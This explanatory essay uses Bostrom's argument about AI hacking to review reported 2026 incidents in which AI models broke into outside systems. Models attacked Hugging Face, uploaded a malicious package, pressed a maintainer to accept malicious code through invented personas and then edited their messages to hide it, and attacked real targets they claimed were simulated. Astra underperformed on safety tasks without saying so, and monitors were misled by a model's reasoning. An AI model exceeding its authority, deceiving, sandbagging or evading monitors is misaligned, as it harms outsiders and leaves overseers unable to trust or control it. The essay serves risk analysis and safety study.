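An AI model can also break into systems that nobody told it to attack. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hacking as one of six "superpowers" that could give an AI system power over the world. By hacking, a system could run itself on other people's computers, steal money, escape the machine that confined it, or seize infrastructure. Bostrom did not assume that the system would be hostile. Even one told to prove a theorem could have a reason to take computers and money, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

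Bostrom had in mind an AI far more intelligent than people, but more recent versions of the argument apply to much less capable systems. OpenAI warned in its September announcement about Astra that a misaligned model with advanced hacking ability could cause harm "even in the absence of a malicious user". AISI concluded from its July incident that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research lab, as well as from people who misuse public models.

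### Four premises

The argument has four premises: the model can break into well-protected computers, it sometimes acts outside its instructions, the people responsible don't notice or stop it in time, and the access it gains leads to large harm. A disaster of this kind requires all four, so strong evidence against any one of them would be reassuring.

But the premises are not independent, because greater capability may make several of them more likely at once. Suppose a model able to break into a system has a 10% chance of trying to do so without permission, a 10% chance of going unnoticed if it tries, and a 10% chance of then causing large harm. The chance of all three is 0.1%. If each chance is twice as high for a more capable model, the chance of all three is eight times as high.

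The premise about ability has the strongest support. Both Astra models broke into AISI's hardest test network, though Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The premise may also be stronger than the argument needs, because the models in the 2026 incidents mostly affected ordinary companies, volunteers and websites, many of which are much easier to attack than a hardened network.

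### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which models had to develop exploits. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, instead broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for information that would help them do well on the test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

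Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The company detected the intrusion itself and investigated it largely with AI. OpenAI's role became public on 21 July, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

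OpenAI paused some training, isolated its research systems more strictly, and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists regular automated security tests and a centralised process for handling incidents. The company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the research systems where it began did not have them.

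### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. By September, it had found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the model had a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The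 model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic notified the affected parties and set stricter requirements for outside companies that run such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for attempts to leave a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

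### AISI's July test

AISI's incident began with a similar task on a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst one, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public project, using invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target relies on.

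After someone challenged the code, the agent also edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. Anthropic found no concealment or coordination in its own four incidents, so the AISI case was worse in these respects. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended limits, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents crossed those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI now checks that each task can be solved within its limits and controls internet access more tightly.

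### Actions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from the company's evaluations and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Models ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required payment or permission, and evaded limits on a web-reading tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each of them.

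Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These incidents show that models sometimes act outside their instructions, but not how often. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found six runs, or roughly one in 23,500, that made up its first three incidents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Most of Anthropic's transcripts probably came from easier tasks, weaker models or runs with no connection to the internet. A single overall rate would therefore be of little use for predicting how often a particular model will do this in a particular use.

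### What the model was told and what it did

In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer. During the incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by rerunning the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from there. They edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

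After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition worked far better than the evidence about who would be hurt, but a 12% failure rate is still too high for such an instruction.

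Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. For example, Mythos 5 took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many real programmers use such tools. It also treated dates in 2026 as artificial, though it was released in June 2026.

Anthropic reached a similar view of its own Mythos 5 incident. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual pieces of evidence without the history of the task. Anthropic had first reported that the model believed it was in a simulation, but later acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the model wrote.

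The cause is uncertain. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete a task. Anthropic, which can examine the training, found biased reasoning there but no increase in it as training went on, which is evidence against training having directly rewarded it. Anthropic also found that more training in alignment (reliably acting as developers intend, including respecting limits) reduced the behaviour. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, so AISI's explanation is still possible.

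Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the result depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Comparing models

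To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI wrote 100 other scenarios and had software simulate everything the models encountered. In each one, the model had a hacking task with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
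|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
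| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The stated reasons matter because a model that stops only when it gets stuck may go further once it becomes more capable. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

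Astra's 32% seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra never tried to cheat in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. The two models rank in the opposite order in AISI's simulations. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release and published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, 25 days after the release. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the slightly lower figure of 29.2% from that first report.

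Both results can be true because the tests measured different behaviour. OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the infrastructure around its test instead of solving a very hard task. AISI tested whether a model that had failed many times would attack an outsider whose software might offer a way in. A model could learn not to attack the test infrastructure but still attack outsiders.

OpenAI also built its test after the Hugging Face incident, while it was training Astra to respect restrictions. If the training covered similar situations, the perfect score is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI revised its system card six days after the release to explain how the test related to training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

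Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. It attacked in 32% of AISI's runs and stated that its tools' results were fabricated in 89%, so at least 21% of runs contained both, which is well over half of the runs with an attack. It might attack real people less often. But Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated when it attacked real ones, so such a statement can't excuse the behaviour. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

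Results vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's version of the scenario, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's simulations. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, so that conclusion is fairly secure, but the exact percentages don't predict what the models will do elsewhere.

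In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work, based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is also compatible with AISI's result. Few coding tasks involve repeated failure at a hacking exercise, so a model can behave better on average and still behave worse in that situation.

### Finishing the task or pursuing another goal

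A model that attacks an outsider to complete its task is different from one that has its own goal. Anthropic gives examples of the latter, such as a model protecting another model or steering a human colleague against the user's instructions. Solvable tasks, clear limits and permission to give up should all help if the model is only trying to finish its task. A model with its own goal might keep pursuing it across tasks, and would have a reason to hide this.

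The models seem to have broken into systems as a means of completing their tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and AISI considers the deception in its own case a by-product of pursuing the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that it was not authorised, which is hard to explain if the attack itself was the goal.

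This weakens the idea that the models were plotting, but it fits Bostrom's argument quite well, because he expected systems to seek resources as a means to something else. During its incident, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a service it needed for a small exercise. A longer or more ambitious task would give a model more reasons to seek money.

Some of the evidence is less comforting. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found Astra quietly underperforming on safety research tasks, including attacks meant to expose weaknesses in AI systems. Taking shortcuts to finish a task well can't explain doing it badly. One innocent explanation is that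 training Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests also made it reluctant to do similar legitimate work, but that would not explain why it did worse without saying so.

### Whether anyone notices in time

Detection was poor in 2026. Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's models. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised an alarm. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* says the institute had already reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability a week before that alarm. Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it searched old transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

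Closer monitoring can fix most of these failures, since nobody was watching the runs closely as they happened. Anthropic reports that its new blocking system reliably catches this behaviour, and that the filters on Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. These results slightly overstate how well the safeguards work, because the engineers already knew what they were looking for.

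A monitor can read all of a model's written reasoning and still draw the wrong conclusion if the model misdescribes what it is doing, whether by mistake or because the false description is convenient. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Judging actions separately from the reasoning would help, but the monitor would then need a reliable list of permitted targets. Kovacs reports that OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed Astra's underperformance, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Astra was instructed to hide it.

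### From access to large harm

The premise about large harm has the least support so far. The known damage includes exposed data, stolen credentials and deleted records, which is serious for the victims but far from catastrophic. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute to later catastrophes. The 2026 incidents don't refute that claim, because it concerned weaker models and much larger harm.

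The models' narrow goals probably limited the damage. An agent whose only goal is to find a hidden string gains nothing by attacking a power station, or by continuing after it finds the string. Its developer can also end its run, as AISI did, unless the agent has gained computing power somewhere else. Bostrom's scenario requires an agent that has done this and is skilled enough to avoid being shut down there too.

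But an agent could cause large harm by accident without taking any of those steps. Opus 4.7 deleted records while attacking the wrong company, which could have been a hospital or a payment system. Malicious code in a widely used package could reach far more than 15 systems before anyone removed it. Such accidents seem a more immediate danger than a lasting escape because they require only one badly supervised run and an unlucky choice of target.

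In AISI's incident, a careful maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment. AISI concluded that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them. Isolating test systems from the internet would protect outsiders even when the model behaves badly and nobody is watching, but it can't protect them from agents that companies connect to the internet to do useful work.
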